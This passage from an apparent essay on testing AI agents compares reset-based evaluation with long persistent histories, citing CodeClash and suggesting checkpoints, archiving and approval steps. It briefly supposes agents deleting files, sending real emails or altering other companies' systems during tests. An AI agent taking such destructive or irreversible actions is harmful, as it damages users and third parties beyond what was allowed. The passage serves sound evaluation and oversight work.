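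In CodeClash, which John Yang and colleagues released later that year, language models compete over several rounds, and each model improves its own program between rounds. The programs grew messier and more repetitive over the rounds, which a test that restored the original code each time could not have shown. The study included 25,200 rounds in 1,680 tournaments, so the sample size for a claim about whole tournaments is at most 1,680.

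Even a test that is supposed to reset may leave permanent effects. If an agent can reach the internet, it may send a real email or alter files on another company's computers, and restoring the test environment won't undo either. The runs may also influence each other. If the agents in 1,000 parallel runs can exchange messages, their results are no longer independent and usually provide less evidence than 1,000 independent runs would.

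### Keeping the benefits of resets

Resets let an engineer repeat a failure until she understands it and compare two versions of an agent from the same starting point. In a persistent folder, she may be unable to tell whether a failure at task 60 was the agent's fault or a result of the mess from task 12. Resets also provide hundreds of cases with the resources needed for a few long histories, and an agent that deletes every file in a sealed copy does no harm. Reset tests measure the right thing for an agent that will always work in fresh copies, such as one that answers each question in a new session and changes nothing else.

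An engineer can keep most of these advantages by resetting whole histories instead of single tasks. With the growing risk in the earlier example, 2,000 tasks with a reset before each one would produce about two failures. If she instead ran the 2,000 tasks as 20 simulated histories of 100 tasks each, about 18 or 19 of the histories would contain a failure.

She can also save the folder at several points and run many continuations from each. About one in 1,000 runs would fail from a fresh folder, and about 26 in 1,000 would fail from folders with 50 earlier tasks, so she would see the risk growing. The saved folders should come from several histories, because continuations from a single history share its peculiarities. They should also come from the version of the agent she plans to release, since another version would leave different traces. Simulated histories still leave out colleagues who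 change their habits because of the assistant, unless she models them or tests with real people.

The firm can also make deployment more like the test. If somebody restores the folder to good order after every ten tasks, and this removes all the added risk, the chance of completing 100 tasks without a serious failure rises from 7% to 72%. Moving files to an archive instead of deleting them makes such repairs possible. The assistant can prepare irreversible actions, such as sending a contract to a customer, and wait for approval. If the longest test history had 100 tasks, the tests provide no evidence about task 101, so the firm can stop the assistant after 100 and inspect the folder before letting it continue.
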